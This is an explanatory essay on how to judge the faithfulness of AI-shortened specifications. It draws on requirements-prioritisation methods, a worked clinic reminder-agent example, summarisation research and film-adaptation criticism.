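# Judging Faithfulness When an AI Must Shorten a Long Specification

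## The task: shortening a specification that does not fit

A specification is a document or set of instructions that states what a product or an agent must and must not do. Examples include a software team's requirements document, a hospital's policy on contacting patients, and a page of standing instructions for an AI assistant. Eventually someone needs a shorter version, often produced by an AI system, and some of the content is cut. The person who wrote the original, or who relies on it, has to be able to tell whether the right content stayed.

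The unit to watch is the requirement, meaning one demand that a person could check separately, together with its conditions and exceptions. The international standard for the field, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Life cycle processes — Requirements engineering* (2018), defines it similarly, as a statement of a need along with its constraints and conditions, where a condition is the circumstance in which the requirement applies. Much of the damage from shortening comes from losing these constraints and conditions. "Text the patient" and "text the patient, unless she has asked for letters" are different requirements, but the exception looks easy to trim.

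### What real specifications contain

Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, studied the specifications that software developers now write for AI coding agents to build from. They interviewed 21 practitioners, read discussions on Reddit and analysed 266 active and popular public repositories (shared folders that hold a software project's files). A language model labelled the content of 1,000 documents and had to quote a passage to support each label. Nearly all the documents state requirements: what the software must do, how to tell that it works, and what is out of scope. But 77.6% also state how to build it, and in 58.2% this detail fills a section or more. Three quarters of the specifications with such detail name particular classes, functions, file paths, data structures or library versions. An estimated 82% describe new features.

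Cutting all the implementation detail from a specification will remove some things that the author put in on purpose. One tool maker among the interviewees roughly held that the problem statement, key decisions and acceptance tests carry the intent, and that the rest is context for the agent. Other practitioners, though, had added detail precisely where the agent could not have worked it out, such as a company's internal interfaces or the rules of its trade.

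Individual files are short. Leaving out one tool's archive of past changes, the median repository holds 19 specifications and the median specification is 673 words long, so a repository at both medians would hold about 12,800 words. These figures describe public projects, and one tool, OpenSpec, supplied 78.4% of the files in the sample. The content labels may also contain errors. The labelling model received only the first 3,000 and last 1,000 words of documents over 6,000 words, with the cut marked, so the study itself had to shorten some specifications.

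### Where the limit comes from

A large language model, the kind of system behind Claude or ChatGPT, reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent as an application that calls such a model repeatedly and carries out the actions the model requests, such as reading a file or running a search.

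Claude Fable 5.2 has a context window of a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, which equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. A million tokens is therefore about 2,500 pages, so a single specification nearly always fits if nothing else needs the space. On a long job, the conversation, the files the agent has opened and the results of its searches also take up space. When the window fills up, the agent replaces its earlier context with a summary, a step known as compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, instructions about how to work and what to avoid disappear during compaction 6 times more often than instructions about what to build.

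Other limits are much smaller. OpenAI's coding agent Codex collects standing instructions from files in a project, starting at the top folder and working down to its working folder. By default it stops adding files once they total 32 KiB, or some five thousand English words. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* gives the example of a payments folder whose file forbids the agent to change certain access keys without notifying the security team. Codex adds the files closest to the work last, so if the files exceeded the limit, that prohibition would be among the first instructions left out, even though nobody would have judged it unimportant.

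Handovers between agents also limit length. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes a lead agent that gives part of a job to a sub-agent, which may work through tens of thousands of tokens and often returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Each of these limits is a budget, meaning a maximum length for the short version in words or tokens.

Shortening a specification may also help when all of it fits. Anthropic advises users of its coding agent to keep each instruction file under 200 lines, because longer files reduce adherence. Experiments support this advice. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026), models followed about 96% of instructions when given only one. With twenty at once, the share fell to 60% for a Sonnet model, 43% for a Gemini model and 20% for GPT-5-mini, and no error message identified the ignored instructions. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026),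 five models wrote a short essay under 10 to 160 simultaneous rules. By 80 rules, none produced a response that satisfied them all.

That evidence needs some discounting, because most of the essay rules demanded or banned particular words and all of them applied to the same essay, whereas many requirements in an ordinary specification don't apply most of the time. There are also remedies other than shortening. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reports that repeating the instruction at the end of the prompt in many cases restores the rate at which models follow all their instructions at once to 90–100%. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* tested rewriting the instructions, which it recommends for smaller, faster models but finds unnecessary for the best ones. The overload argument for shortening is therefore strongest for a cheap model that has to follow many rules at once.

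Another option is to leave the specification whole and let the agent consult it. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* mentions storing specifications alongside the code for this purpose. This works well for facts that the agent knows it needs, but less well for prohibitions. An agent about to cancel an appointment has no particular reason to look up a rule against doing so unless its context already mentions that such a rule exists. Someone still has to write a short text to tell the agent about the rule.

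### Why some loss is unavoidable

A writer can shorten a specification by removing repetition and tightening sentences, and a reader can still recover everything the original required. Shortening it further is lossy compression, which means nobody can fully recover the original from the result.

Better writing cannot postpone that point forever. Suppose a specification settles twenty independent yes-or-no questions, so that there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible specifications. A short version with room for only ten yes-or-no answers can take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 forms. On average, about a thousand specifications must therefore share each short version, and a reader who has only the short version cannot tell which of them the author wrote.

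Tirmazi and colleagues put the problem in general terms. They treat the agent's context as a set of items, each item *x* with a size *s(x)*. A method that works by selection may keep a set *S* of items only if their sizes add up to no more than the budget *B*:

Σ *s(x)* ≤ *B*, summed over the items *x* in *S*.

A question then arrives, and the answer must come from *S* alone. A summariser may write anything within the budget, so for some sets of questions it needs strictly less space than selection does. Even so, the smallest budget that suffices to answer a set of questions within a given error equals the problem's one-way communication complexity, which is the fewest bits that one party must send to a second when only the second knows the question and cannot write back. The theorem does not give this minimum for a policy written in English, which may contain plenty of padding. But it does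 imply that no summariser, however clever, can shorten every text to any length without loss.

In this model, the summariser commits to the short version before the question arrives. If it knows which questions are likely, it can use its limited space for those, but with no such knowledge it has to spread that space across many possible questions. For a specification, the author's priorities provide much of this knowledge, because they indicate which omissions will cause problems.

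### A clinic's reminder agent

In an invented example, a clinic wants an AI agent to remind patients of their appointments. Its manager has written a specification with ten requirements and rated the importance of each from 1 to 10, which real authors often fail to do. Two are hard requirements, meaning that a short version that loses either one is unacceptable, whatever else it keeps.

| Item | Requirement | Words | Author's weight |
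|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Remind patients 48 hours ahead | 20 | 10 |
| R2 | Let patients confirm, cancel or rebook by reply | 25 | 8 |
| R3 | Never name a diagnosis or department | 20 | 9 (hard) |
| R4 | Never cancel without the patient's explicit confirmation | 15 | 9 (hard) |
| R5 | Use the patient's language | 20 | 6 |
| R6 | Send a weekly report of missed appointments | 30 | 4 |
| R7 | Include the clinic logo | 20 | 1 |
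| R8 | Offer freed slots to the waiting list | 35 | 5 |
| R9 | Keep message logs for seven years | 25 | 7 |
| R10 | Open with a friendly greeting | 10 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **220** | **61** |

The table abbreviates the requirements, but its word counts are for the full text. The agent's instruction field can hold only 110 words, half of what the manager wrote.

The two candidate versions each reproduce five of the ten requirements word for word. Version A keeps R1, R2, R5, R8 and R10, and uses all 110 words. It describes an agent that patients would find pleasant to deal with, because it reminds them in their own language, greets them, takes their replies and fills the gaps they leave. Version B keeps R1, R2, R3, R4 and R9, and uses 105 words. It also covers reminders and replies, but uses the rest of its space for the two prohibitions and the rule about records.

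### Three ways to fail

A short version can contradict a requirement. R4 forbids the agent to cancel an appointment without the patient's explicit confirmation. "Cancel appointments that patients do not confirm" uses nearly the same words but tells the agent to do what R4 forbids. A short version can also invent a requirement, such as a second reminder on the morning of the visit that the manager never asked for. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) likewise distinguishes summary sentences that contradict the source from fabricated ones, which neither the source nor outside knowledge supports.

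It can also keep the wrong requirements, such as the logo instead of the privacy rule, even if every sentence is exact. Two measures from information retrieval describe this failure. Precision is the share of kept items that belonged in the short version, and recall is the share of items belonging there that were kept. If an author would have kept six requirements, and a summariser keeps five, four of them from the author's list, precision is 4/5 and recall is 4/6. Anthropic advises engineers who write compaction instructions to maximise recall first and then improve precision. This order makes sense because an unnecessary sentence wastes space, while the agent may be unable to recover a missing one.

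Coverage is recall applied to the whole specification, or the share of the source's requirements that survive with their meaning intact. Plain coverage counts the logo and the privacy rule equally. Weighted coverage counts each requirement in proportion to its priority, so in the clinic's case losing R7 removes 1 point of 61 and losing R3 removes 9. Both measures require a judge, the person or AI model that decides whether a requirement has survived.

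The remaining failure is not telling the reader that anything was lost. A nurse who receives five requirements under the heading "Rules for the reminder agent" cannot tell that there were ten. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) raises the same problem for agents that work from summaries of their own history. Errors in a summary cannot be detected from the summary alone, and what the summariser considers important may not match what the agent will need later. Disclosure also takes up space, and version B has five words left for it while version A has none.

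Researchers who study automatic summaries usually use "faithful" to mean only that a summary avoids the first of these failures. In a typical example, *Averaging Bias* (2026) instructs its AI judge to count a sentence as faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. An early large-scale study by Maynez and colleagues found invented content in over 30% of machine-written summaries, according to *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026), so the field had good reason to address that problem first. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, note that many benchmarks still measure only invented content.

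Their own benchmark scores completeness separately, and the two scores can differ widely. On English documents, Gemma 2 scored 87.0% for faithfulness in the narrow sense, slightly ahead of Gemini 1.5 Pro at 86.2%. On completeness, which measures how many of the key facts a reader could infer from the summary, Gemma 2 scored 37.1% and Gemini 54.8%. Both models are old by now, and their scores may mean little for current ones, but the gap between the measures does not depend on the models' age. A version of the clinic's specification that contained only the logo and the greeting would score perfectly in the narrow sense.

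From here on, accuracy means that the source supports everything in the short version. Faithfulness is broader and requires accuracy, a selection that follows the stated priorities, and disclosure of the losses. To check accuracy, a judge needs only the specification and the short version. To check the selection, the judge also needs to know what the author cares about, and many specifications do not assign weights to their requirements.

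## Finding out what the author or user would keep

When a specification doesn't give weights to its parts, the judge has to work out the priorities from the text, the people involved, or both. It is best to do this before reading any short version, because otherwise the judge may decide that whatever the summariser kept was what mattered.

### Priority words in the text

Some authors mark priority as they write. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards in documents called RFCs, uses a fixed vocabulary for this. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), which engineers usually call RFC 2119, defines MUST as an absolute requirement and MUST NOT as an absolute prohibition. There may be valid reasons to ignore a SHOULD in particular circumstances, but anyone who does so has to understand and weigh the full implications first. MAY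 means an item is truly optional.

A summariser that runs out of room should therefore drop the MAYs first, but only after checking whether they carry obligations. Under Bradner's definition, a program without an optional feature MUST still be able to work with programs that have it, so cutting the sentence about the option can remove that obligation too. The keywords also help only if authors use them selectively, because a MUST on every line doesn't show which lines matter most. Bradner told authors to use them sparingly, where programs need them to work together or where they limit behaviour that could cause harm.

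Searching for capitals won't find every binding requirement either. Leiba (2017), in *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words*, clarified that key words such as "must" and "should" carry their special meanings only when capitalised, and that a lot of binding text uses none of the key words. The clinic's two hard requirements both begin with "never", which isn't one of them.

Outside internet standards, authors are more likely to write "ideally" or "preferably". *HugSelect* (2026) describes a tool for choosing AI models in which a language model converts such wording into importance weights. The tool uses the four classes of the MoSCoW method: Must have, Should have, Could have and Won't have. This is quick, but it relies on authors choosing their words carefully, and many people write "must" out of habit.

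MoSCoW is more informative when people assign the classes themselves. The Agile Business Consortium recommends asking what happens if the project fails to meet a proposed Must. If the project would be cancelled, the requirement is a Must. If there is a workaround, even a painful manual one, it is a Should or a Could. Similarly, a requirement is hard if the author would refuse to let anyone work from a short version that lacked it. The clinic's manager would refuse a version without the privacy rule (R3). She would probably put up with one that lacked the weekly report (R6), because a receptionist can count missed appointments by hand.

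Authors often answer that everything is a Must. According to the consortium, this often means they haven't split their requirements finely enough. Its example is a backup procedure that should restore a service within four hours but must do so within 24. A summariser with little room could keep the 24-hour limit and drop the four-hour target, but only if someone has noticed that these are separate requirements.

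MoSCoW classes also apply to a particular deadline. A facility for archiving old data may be a Must for a whole project but only a Could for its first release, since the system can run for a few months without it. A judge who uses the first release's list might therefore approve the loss of something essential, which could easily include the clinic's seven-year message logs (R9). The consortium also calls the line between Should and Could quite subjective, and *Selecting Cybersecurity Requirements* (2025) found significant differences in how respondents prioritised should-have and could-have security requirements, but none for must-haves.

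### Asking the author

The simplest thing to ask for is a ranking, but a ranking doesn't show how much more one requirement matters than another. If R1 comes first and R3 second, R3 might matter nearly as much or only half as much. *Feature Request Analysis and Processing* (2025) lists cumulative voting, in which the author or user divides 100 points among the requirements. Giving one requirement 30 points and another 10 means that the first matters three times as much. This gets awkward with long lists, because 100 points spread over 105 requirements average less than one point each.

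Karlsson and Ryan had found relative judgements faster and more accurate than absolute ones, so in *A Cost–Value Approach for Prioritizing Requirements* (1997) they had people compare requirements two at a time. They used Thomas Saaty's Analytic Hierarchy Process. For each pair, the person rates how much more valuable one requirement is than the other, from 1 (equal value) through 3 (slightly more) and 5 (strongly more) up to 9 (extremely more). The reverse comparison gets the reciprocal score.

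Suppose the clinic's manager compares replies by patients (R2), the weekly report (R6) and the logo (R7). She considers R2 slightly more valuable than R6 and strongly more valuable than R7, and R6 slightly more valuable than R7.

| | R2 | R6 | R7 | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.63 |
| R6 | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 0.26 |
| R7 | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.11 |
| **Column total** | 1.53 | 4.33 | 9 | 1.00 |

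The judge finds the shares by dividing each entry by its column total and then averaging each row. For R2 this gives (0.65 + 0.69 + 0.56) / 3 = 0.63. The manager's original ratings of 8, 4 and 1 would give these three requirements 62%, 31% and 8%, so the two methods roughly agree.

Her answers don't fit together perfectly. If R2 is worth three times as much as R6, and R6 three times as much as R7, then R2 should be worth nine times as much as R7, and she said five. To measure the inconsistency, the judge multiplies each entry in a row by the share of the requirement that heads its column, adds up the results, and divides the sum by the row's own share. With perfectly consistent answers, every row would give 3, the number of items. Here the rows give 3.07, 3.03 and 3.01, with an average λ of 3.04. The consistency index for *n* items is

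(λ − *n*) / (*n* − 1) = (3.04 − 3) / 2 = 0.02.

Dividing the index by 0.58, the value for random answers about three items, gives a consistency ratio of 0.03. The usual limit for an acceptable ratio is 0.10.

Now suppose that her preferences had been circular, with R2 preferred to R6, R6 to R7 and R7 to R2, each time by 3. Each requirement would get exactly a third of the value, the same result as a considered tie. But the consistency ratio would be 1.15, so the judge would know to ask her again.

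Karlsson and Ryan tried the method at the telecoms company Ericsson, where a group of experienced project members compared all 91 pairs of 14 requirements in about an hour. Their consistency ratio was 0.18, and ratios above 0.10 are common in practice. The differences in value were still large, with the top four requirements accounting for 61% of the total value and the bottom four for 8%. The most valuable requirement was worth about 20 times as much as the least valuable.

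The participants found the comparisons tedious. A list of *n* requirements needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, so the clinic's ten would need 45, and a list of 105 would need 5,460. The method also ignores dependencies. Offering freed slots to the waiting list (R8) makes little sense if patients can't cancel (R2). *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models for the whole procedure. This removes the tedium, but the weights then reflect the model's priorities instead of the author's, which the judge needs.

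### Weights prepared in advance

The most thorough example of written priorities comes from *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which asked AI agents to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. For each paper, the team first had to decide which results counted and by how much. Two research engineers drafted a scoring guide, or rubric, and revised it over several rounds of internal review. One of the paper's original authors then checked it, often over several more rounds, and clarified which parts of the paper were out of scope. Each rubric took many tens of hours of work over several weeks. The team had to approach 42 authors to find 20 who would take part.

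Each rubric is a tree. The top item requires the agent to reproduce the paper's core contributions. The items below it cover the individual contributions, then finer requirements, and finally the leaves, each of which is a single criterion that an expert could check in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, ranging from 69 to 1,963 per paper. Every item has a weight that expresses its importance relative to the other items under the same parent.

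The judge gives each leaf 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and the same calculation repeats up to the top. Suppose the clinic's manager makes a small tree with two branches, one for useful reminders (weight 2) and one for protecting patients (weight 3). The first branch contains R1 (weight 3) and the patient's language, R5 (weight 1). The second contains R3 (weight 2) and R9 (weight 1). A short version that keeps only R1 and R3 scores 3/4 on the first branch and 2/3 on the second, so its total is

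(2 × 3/4 + 3 × 2/3) / 5 = 0.70.

The tree makes the author's task easier because she compares only items that belong together, but it can also shift weights without her noticing. In this tree, R3 accounts for 3/5 × 2/3, or 40%, of the total. If she adds a third leaf with weight 1 to the same branch, R3's share falls to 30%, although she hasn't changed her mind about privacy. Someone should multiply out the weights and show her the final shares.

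The agents in PaperBench never saw the rubrics and had to infer from each paper what was worth reproducing. A summariser given a specification without priorities has to make a similar inference about what to keep. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other rubrics for the same papers would be equally valid, so even weights that an author has approved are one defensible set among several. Models of early 2025 could not write reliable rubrics on their own. Newer models may be able to, but the author would still have to approve the rubrics.

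### Guessing from clues

Without weights or markers, a judge can start from the stated purpose. If the clinic wants the agent to reduce missed appointments, then reminders, replies and the waiting list all matter. This approach works well for features but poorly for prohibitions, which restrict how the agent pursues its purpose. A summariser guided only by the purpose might well produce version A, which lacks both prohibitions.

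Repetition is weaker evidence. An author may repeat what matters most, but a firm rule needs stating only once. Several people often contribute to a specification, so a repeated point may come from whoever wrote the most. *Reconsidering Requirements Engineering* (2025) warns that AI tools for setting priorities may favour stakeholders who provide more data.

A requirement's position is also a misleading guide to its importance. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier research which found that summarising models tend to favour the beginning and end of a document. But the order of a specification often follows a template or the sequence of the work. RFC 2119 puts its security section seventh out of nine, just before the acknowledgements. In PaperBench's rubrics, later items depend on earlier ones, so the results come after all the preparatory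 steps.

The harm a failure would cause is usually the best clue, because considering it draws attention to prohibitions and rare events. If the agent never learns that it needs explicit confirmation before cancelling (R4), some patients will lose appointments they wanted. But the judge has to know the field to see such consequences. Bradner warned that the security effects of ignoring a MUST or a SHOULD may be very subtle, and that most people who implement a standard have missed the discussions that produced it. At the clinic, missing message logs might go unnoticed until a patient complained years later. The judge also has to consider how likely a failure is, because one can imagine almost any omission leading to disaster.

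Having a language model guess what the author or user would keep has its own problems. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* had 13 models summarise documents in 200, 100, 50, 20 and 10 words, then checked which questions each summary could still answer, on the assumption that a model drops the least important content first. Each model's choices were very stable from one run to the next. But they correlated only weakly or moderately with the model's own ratings of how important the questions were (0.56 at best, where 1 is a perfect match), and even less with the ratings of 18 human experts (0.35 or below).

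These models date from 2024 or earlier. The experts also disagreed with one another. Their average correlation was 0.60 on meeting transcripts but only 0.16 on astrophysics papers, so in some fields a model had almost no common ranking to match. Still, asking a model what it considers important is evidently a poor way to predict what it will keep. *Are We Aligned?* (2025) found a similar gap between how models rated values in the abstract and how they then ranked concrete requirements. Safety produced the most mismatches, because most of the models did not call it extremely important for marketing or streaming services but then gave it high priority in their rankings.

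### Showing the author a draft

An author who struggles to state her priorities may still recognise when a revision has lost something important. *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea. Twenty-six software students and professionals each wrote five requirements for a new programming environment. GPT-4o revised all 130, using some background about each writer, and the writers compared the revisions with their originals.

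The writers mostly preferred the revisions. They typically rated them "better" even at matching their intent, though the improvement was smaller than for readability or clarity. In 43% of cases, the revision included something that the writer had left out but considered important. The original texts in those cases were incomplete records of what the writers wanted, and no judge could have discovered this from the text alone.

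When asked whether any important detail or meaning had disappeared, 20 of the 26 participants said no. Yet when asked more generally about weaknesses, participants made nine comments about lost meaning, lost focus or drift from the topic. The wording of the question may explain some of this, since people may not think of a change of emphasis as a lost detail. Experience also seems to matter. Participants found factual or logical errors in seven revisions, and the ten most experienced participants reported six of them. A judge relying on an author's approval should therefore ask about missing details and shifts of emphasis separately.

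The study measured only people's perceptions, and they knew that an AI had written the revisions. GPT-4o's task was to clarify the requirements rather than shorten them. Losses would probably be more common under a tight length limit, and harder to spot in a specification with 200 requirements than in a set of five.

### When the author, the client and the reader disagree

Others besides the manager have an interest in the clinic's specification. The company that owns the clinic pays for the agent and may want the weekly report as evidence that the money was well spent. The receptionist works alongside the agent and may care most about replies and freed slots, because she has to sort out the mistakes.

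In *When Stakeholder-centric Requirements Engineering is Not Enough* (2026), a team replacing an old software system invited all its stakeholders to put 105 requirements into MoSCoW classes. Fewer than 20% of the requirements got the same class from at least 80% of the stakeholders. The team then discarded every requirement that fewer than half of the voters had rated a Must or a Should, which left 56. This kind of rule settles disagreements without accounting for the consequences of dropping a requirement. If the clinic's privacy officer rated R3 a Must and four colleagues rated it a Could, the rule would discard R3. The team also assumed that colleagues' votes sufficiently represented anyone who missed the deadline.

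Another approach is to score the short version for one reader at a time. *Information Satisfaction* (Cachola, Kriz and colleagues, 2026) describes a reader by a query, which is what the reader wants to know now, and a persona, which is the reader's role, field and information needs. A vaccine researcher and a family doctor could then give the same summary very different scores. For one of the paper's measures, persona recall, a language model breaks the summary into single facts. The model also reads the source, the query and the persona, and lists the information this reader would need. The score is the share of those needs that the summary covers.

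To test persona recall and many existing measures, the team altered summaries of scientific papers in five ways and checked whether the scores changed as expected. Building up a summary sentence by sentence should raise its score. Adding unrelated sentences or rewriting it for a different audience should lower the score, and making the wording longer or shorter without changing the content should leave it about the same. By the team's correlation test, persona recall passed only the sentence-by-sentence test when Llama-3.3-70B was the judge. With the smaller Prometheus-7B, it passed only the tests with unrelated sentences and a different audience. Changes in length alone shifted the score under both judges, which is a serious fault in a measure for short versions. Failing the test with unrelated sentences matters less, because adding them removes nothing the reader needs and so gives a measure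 of recall no reason to fall.

The team also recruited 20 volunteers, including researchers, nurses and students, who described themselves and asked questions from their own work. For each question, two models each wrote one summary with the persona and one without it, and the volunteers chose between the summaries two at a time. They made 420 comparisons over 140 sessions. In the final round, excluding ties, they preferred a summary written with the persona 63% of the time. Knowing about the reader therefore seems to help a model write a better summary, at least if it is the stronger of the two.

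Persona recall could not predict these choices. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored −0.15 with Prometheus as the judge and −0.09 with Llama. The best of the other measures reached only 0.17. Cachola and colleagues point out that persona recall depends on the model's idea of a reader's needs matching the reader's own. It also gives every need equal weight and leaves out what the reader already knows. Both judges were weak by the standards of late 2026, and a current model might draw up a better list of needs. It would still have to guess at weights the reader never stated, so a judge would do better to get the list and the weights from an actual reader.

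### Whose priorities should count

The author knows why each requirement is there, even if she never wrote the reason down. She is also responsible for the result, since patients will complain to the manager if the agent reveals a diagnosis. Readers may be glad to lose some of the duties a specification imposes on them, so the technician who has to store seven years of message logs is not the best person to decide whether R9 is worth 25 words.

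Cachola and colleagues argue that a summary has value only when it helps a particular reader accomplish a particular goal. An author who knows the full text may fill gaps in the short version without noticing them, while a reader can say what she already knows. An experienced nurse hardly needs telling that a diagnosis is confidential, but a temporary worker or an AI agent might. However, a reader cannot ask for a rule she has never heard of, which is a serious weakness when the rule is a prohibition.

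A judge can respect both by asking them different questions. The author, or whoever is accountable for the result, should name the hard requirements. The intended reader can then say which of the other requirements would be useful and which are common knowledge. A paying client may have the authority to change the specification, but until it is changed, the client's preferences don't alter what it requires. The Agile Business Consortium recommends a similar arrangement for projects, in which a business representative has to explain why a disputed requirement is a Must, and everyone agrees early about who will settle disagreements. Hard requirements shouldn't be put to a vote, because the people they protect may not have one. R3 and R4, for example, protect the patients, who didn't write the specification and don't pay for it or work from it.

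### When nobody has stated a priority

If the priorities are missing, the judge should ask the manager about them. The conversation can be short. Versions A and B both keep R1 and R2 and both lose R6 and R7, so her views on those four don't help the judge choose between the versions. The judge only needs to know whether privacy, confirmed cancellations and message logs matter more to her than the patient's language, the waiting list and a greeting.

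When the author has left and nobody else can speak for her, the judge can score each version under several weightings, for instance with all requirements equal, with weights based on the cost of failure, and with weights from the intended reader. The judge should show the results side by side rather than average them, because an average would hide that the choice depends on priorities nobody has set. If the same version wins under every weighting, the missing priorities don't affect the choice. If the winner changes, the judge should say which priorities favour which version and leave the choice to someone with the authority to make it.

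## What studies of film adaptation show about cutting a long source

An AI that knows the author's priorities still has to decide how to cut. Screenwriters have faced this problem for over a century because a novel rarely fits into two hours, and critics have argued for decades about which cuts are faithful. Many viewers will never read the book, just as many people who work from a shortened specification will never open the original.

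Film adaptations often cut their sources severely. Harold (2018), in *The Value of Fidelity in Adaptation*, notes that feature films normally last between 90 and 180 minutes, while most novels and plays would take far longer to act out. Kenneth Branagh's *Hamlet* (1996), the only film of the play with all the dialogue, lasts just over four hours. Pial, Salim and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Film Adaptation through Narrative Alignment*, estimate that *Anna Karenina* fills 1,264 pages of 300 words and the script of the 2012 film fills 93. The script is about 7% of the novel's length, whereas the clinic's manager can keep half of her specification.

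### What a new medium can carry

Brian McFarlane's *Novel to Film* (1996) offers two tools for comparing a book with its film. One separates what a filmmaker can transfer from what has to be re-created. Venuti (2007) explains in *Adaptation Translation Critique* that McFarlane considers the "narrative" (story, setting and characters) transferable because it isn't tied to one system of signs. "Enunciation", which includes tone and point of view, is closely tied to the medium, so a film has to produce similar effects by its own means. For example, a film can show what happens to Pip in *Great Expectations*, but it has no direct equivalent of Pip narrating every page.

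A shortened specification is usually still text, so in principle nearly everything in the original is transferable. But layout can carry meaning too. A heading such as "Urgent appointments only" limits every rule below it, and a summariser that moves one of those rules into a plain list makes it apply more broadly, even if its wording stays the same.

McFarlane's other tool is a distinction the French critic Roland Barthes makes in *An Introduction to the Structural Analysis of Narrative* (1975) between cardinal functions, the events the plot depends on, and catalysers, which fill the space between them. Deleting a cardinal function changes the story, whereas a reader who is missing a catalyser loses some texture but can still follow what happens.

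A scene from the second Harry Potter book, which Pial and colleagues compare with its film script, illustrates the difference. Harry and Ron run at the magical barrier that leads to their train and bounce off it. Because the barrier stays shut, they miss the train and decide to fly to school in a car. The closed barrier is a cardinal function, while the owl shrieking on the station floor is a catalyser. The script keeps the crash and the missed train but leaves out the owl.

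The script also gives Harry a line that belongs to Ron in the book. McFarlane would not necessarily count this as a loss, because he borrowed the folklorist Vladimir Propp's idea that different characters can perform the same function in a story. But in a specification, who does something is usually part of the requirement. The clinic's agent needs the patient's confirmation before it cancels an appointment (R4), and a version that accepts the receptionist's confirmation instead changes the rule.

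### Keeping the story or keeping the themes

Harold argues that people mean several things when they call a film faithful, and he concentrates on two. Story fidelity is the degree to which a film tells the same story as the book, which for Harold means that the audience imagines the same events in the same sequence. Thematic fidelity is the degree to which a film preserves the book's themes. Harold follows the philosopher Monroe Beardsley in treating a theme as a general subject, such as the importance of forgiveness, rather than a claim that can be true or false, such as that forgiveness is important.

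A film can be faithful to its source's story without being faithful to its themes, or the reverse. Joe Wright's film of *Atonement* (2007) keeps the novel's main events and characters and much of its dialogue. In the novel, Briony is a writer who tries to work through her guilt by writing, and part of the book is her attempt. Harold agrees with a reviewer who found that the film lost this theme. He suggests that presenting the film as Briony's own student film might have preserved more of it, though this would have changed the story. Christopher Nolan's *Memento* (2000) added most of its events and major characters to a very short story by his brother, but it explores the same connection between memory and a person's control over his own future.

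Harold thinks that thematic fidelity usually makes a film better as art and that story fidelity usually doesn't. His premise is that people value art partly for the human achievement in it. Transferring a story from page to screen is mostly straightforward, apart from deciding what to cut. Stanley Kubrick used the novel *A Clockwork Orange* as his working script on set. Some stories are harder to transfer, such as *Catch-22* with its jumbled chronology, but conveying a theme nearly always takes invention. Patricia Highsmith conveyed double-crossing in *Strangers on a Train* through her handling of the characters' thoughts, whereas Alfred Hitchcock used lines and movements that cross in the frame. Harold concludes that this skill deserves praise.

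Harold's argument is about what deserves admiration, which hardly matters for a specification. He compares adapting stories with abridging novels, which takes careful reading and judgement but earns so little artistic credit that abridgers often work anonymously. Anyone who shortens a specification is in the abridger's position. The clinic needs its agent to follow the rules, whether or not shortening them took any imagination.

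When shortening a specification, something like story fidelity has to come first. A thematic summary of the clinic's specification might read "Treat patients considerately and respect their privacy." This captures the spirit of several requirements but is too general to check. An agent could text a patient about her appointment in the oncology department without clearly violating the summary, although R3 forbids it. A sentence about the specification's purpose can still be worth adding to the rules, since it may help an agent with cases they don't cover.

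Harold also considers an objection based on *Starship Troopers*. Robert Heinlein's novel celebrates military strength, and Paul Verhoeven's 1997 film satirises it. Harold accepts that reversing a book's message can be an artistic achievement, but he still counts thematic fidelity as a virtue. In a shortened specification, reversing the original's meaning is one of the most dangerous errors.

### Why Tolkien preferred selection to compression

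In September 1957, representatives of an American company that wanted to make an animated film of *The Lord of the Rings* visited J.R.R. Tolkien and gave him a synopsis. *Tolkien, our Judge of Peter Jackson* (Ferré, 2004) quotes a published letter in which he told his publisher that "an abridgement by selection" with good pictures would be pleasant. But he called the proposed script a compression. Tolkien Gateway's *Letter 201* summarises his complaints as overcrowding, confusion, blurred climaxes and general degradation.

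In a 1958 letter to Forrest J. Ackerman, who had brought him the film project, Tolkien again distinguished "contraction" from the necessary reduction or selection of scenes. Selection removes some scenes and leaves the others enough space to be effective, while contraction keeps most of the scenes but takes that space from each.

The clinic's manager has the same choice. Versions A and B both select some of the ten items. A compressed version would fit all ten into the same 110 words, so R4 would shrink from 15 words to seven or eight. It might become "Confirm all cancellations with the patient", which an agent could satisfy by cancelling first and sending a confirmation afterwards. R3 might become "Keep messages confidential", with no mention of diagnoses or departments.

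A careful writer can safely compress many requirements by removing spare words. But a compressed version looks complete even when part of a requirement is gone. A manager who checks it against her list will find something about cancellations and something about confidentiality, and may tick off both. Leaving out a whole requirement is easier to notice, because anyone with the list can see that it is missing.

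Tolkien's other main complaint was the script's choice of material. He thought it made no serious attempt to represent "the heart of the tale", the journey of the characters who carry the Ring, and had "murdered" the last and most important part. Tolkien Gateway's *Letter 210* describes his objection that fights and magic had more or less replaced the story. Bounding Into Comics' *J.R.R. Tolkien Torched a Lord of the Rings Film Treatment* quotes his broader view that poor films often exaggerate and add unwarranted material through "not perceiving where the core of the original lies". This script's additions included a fairy castle and orcs with feathers and beaks.

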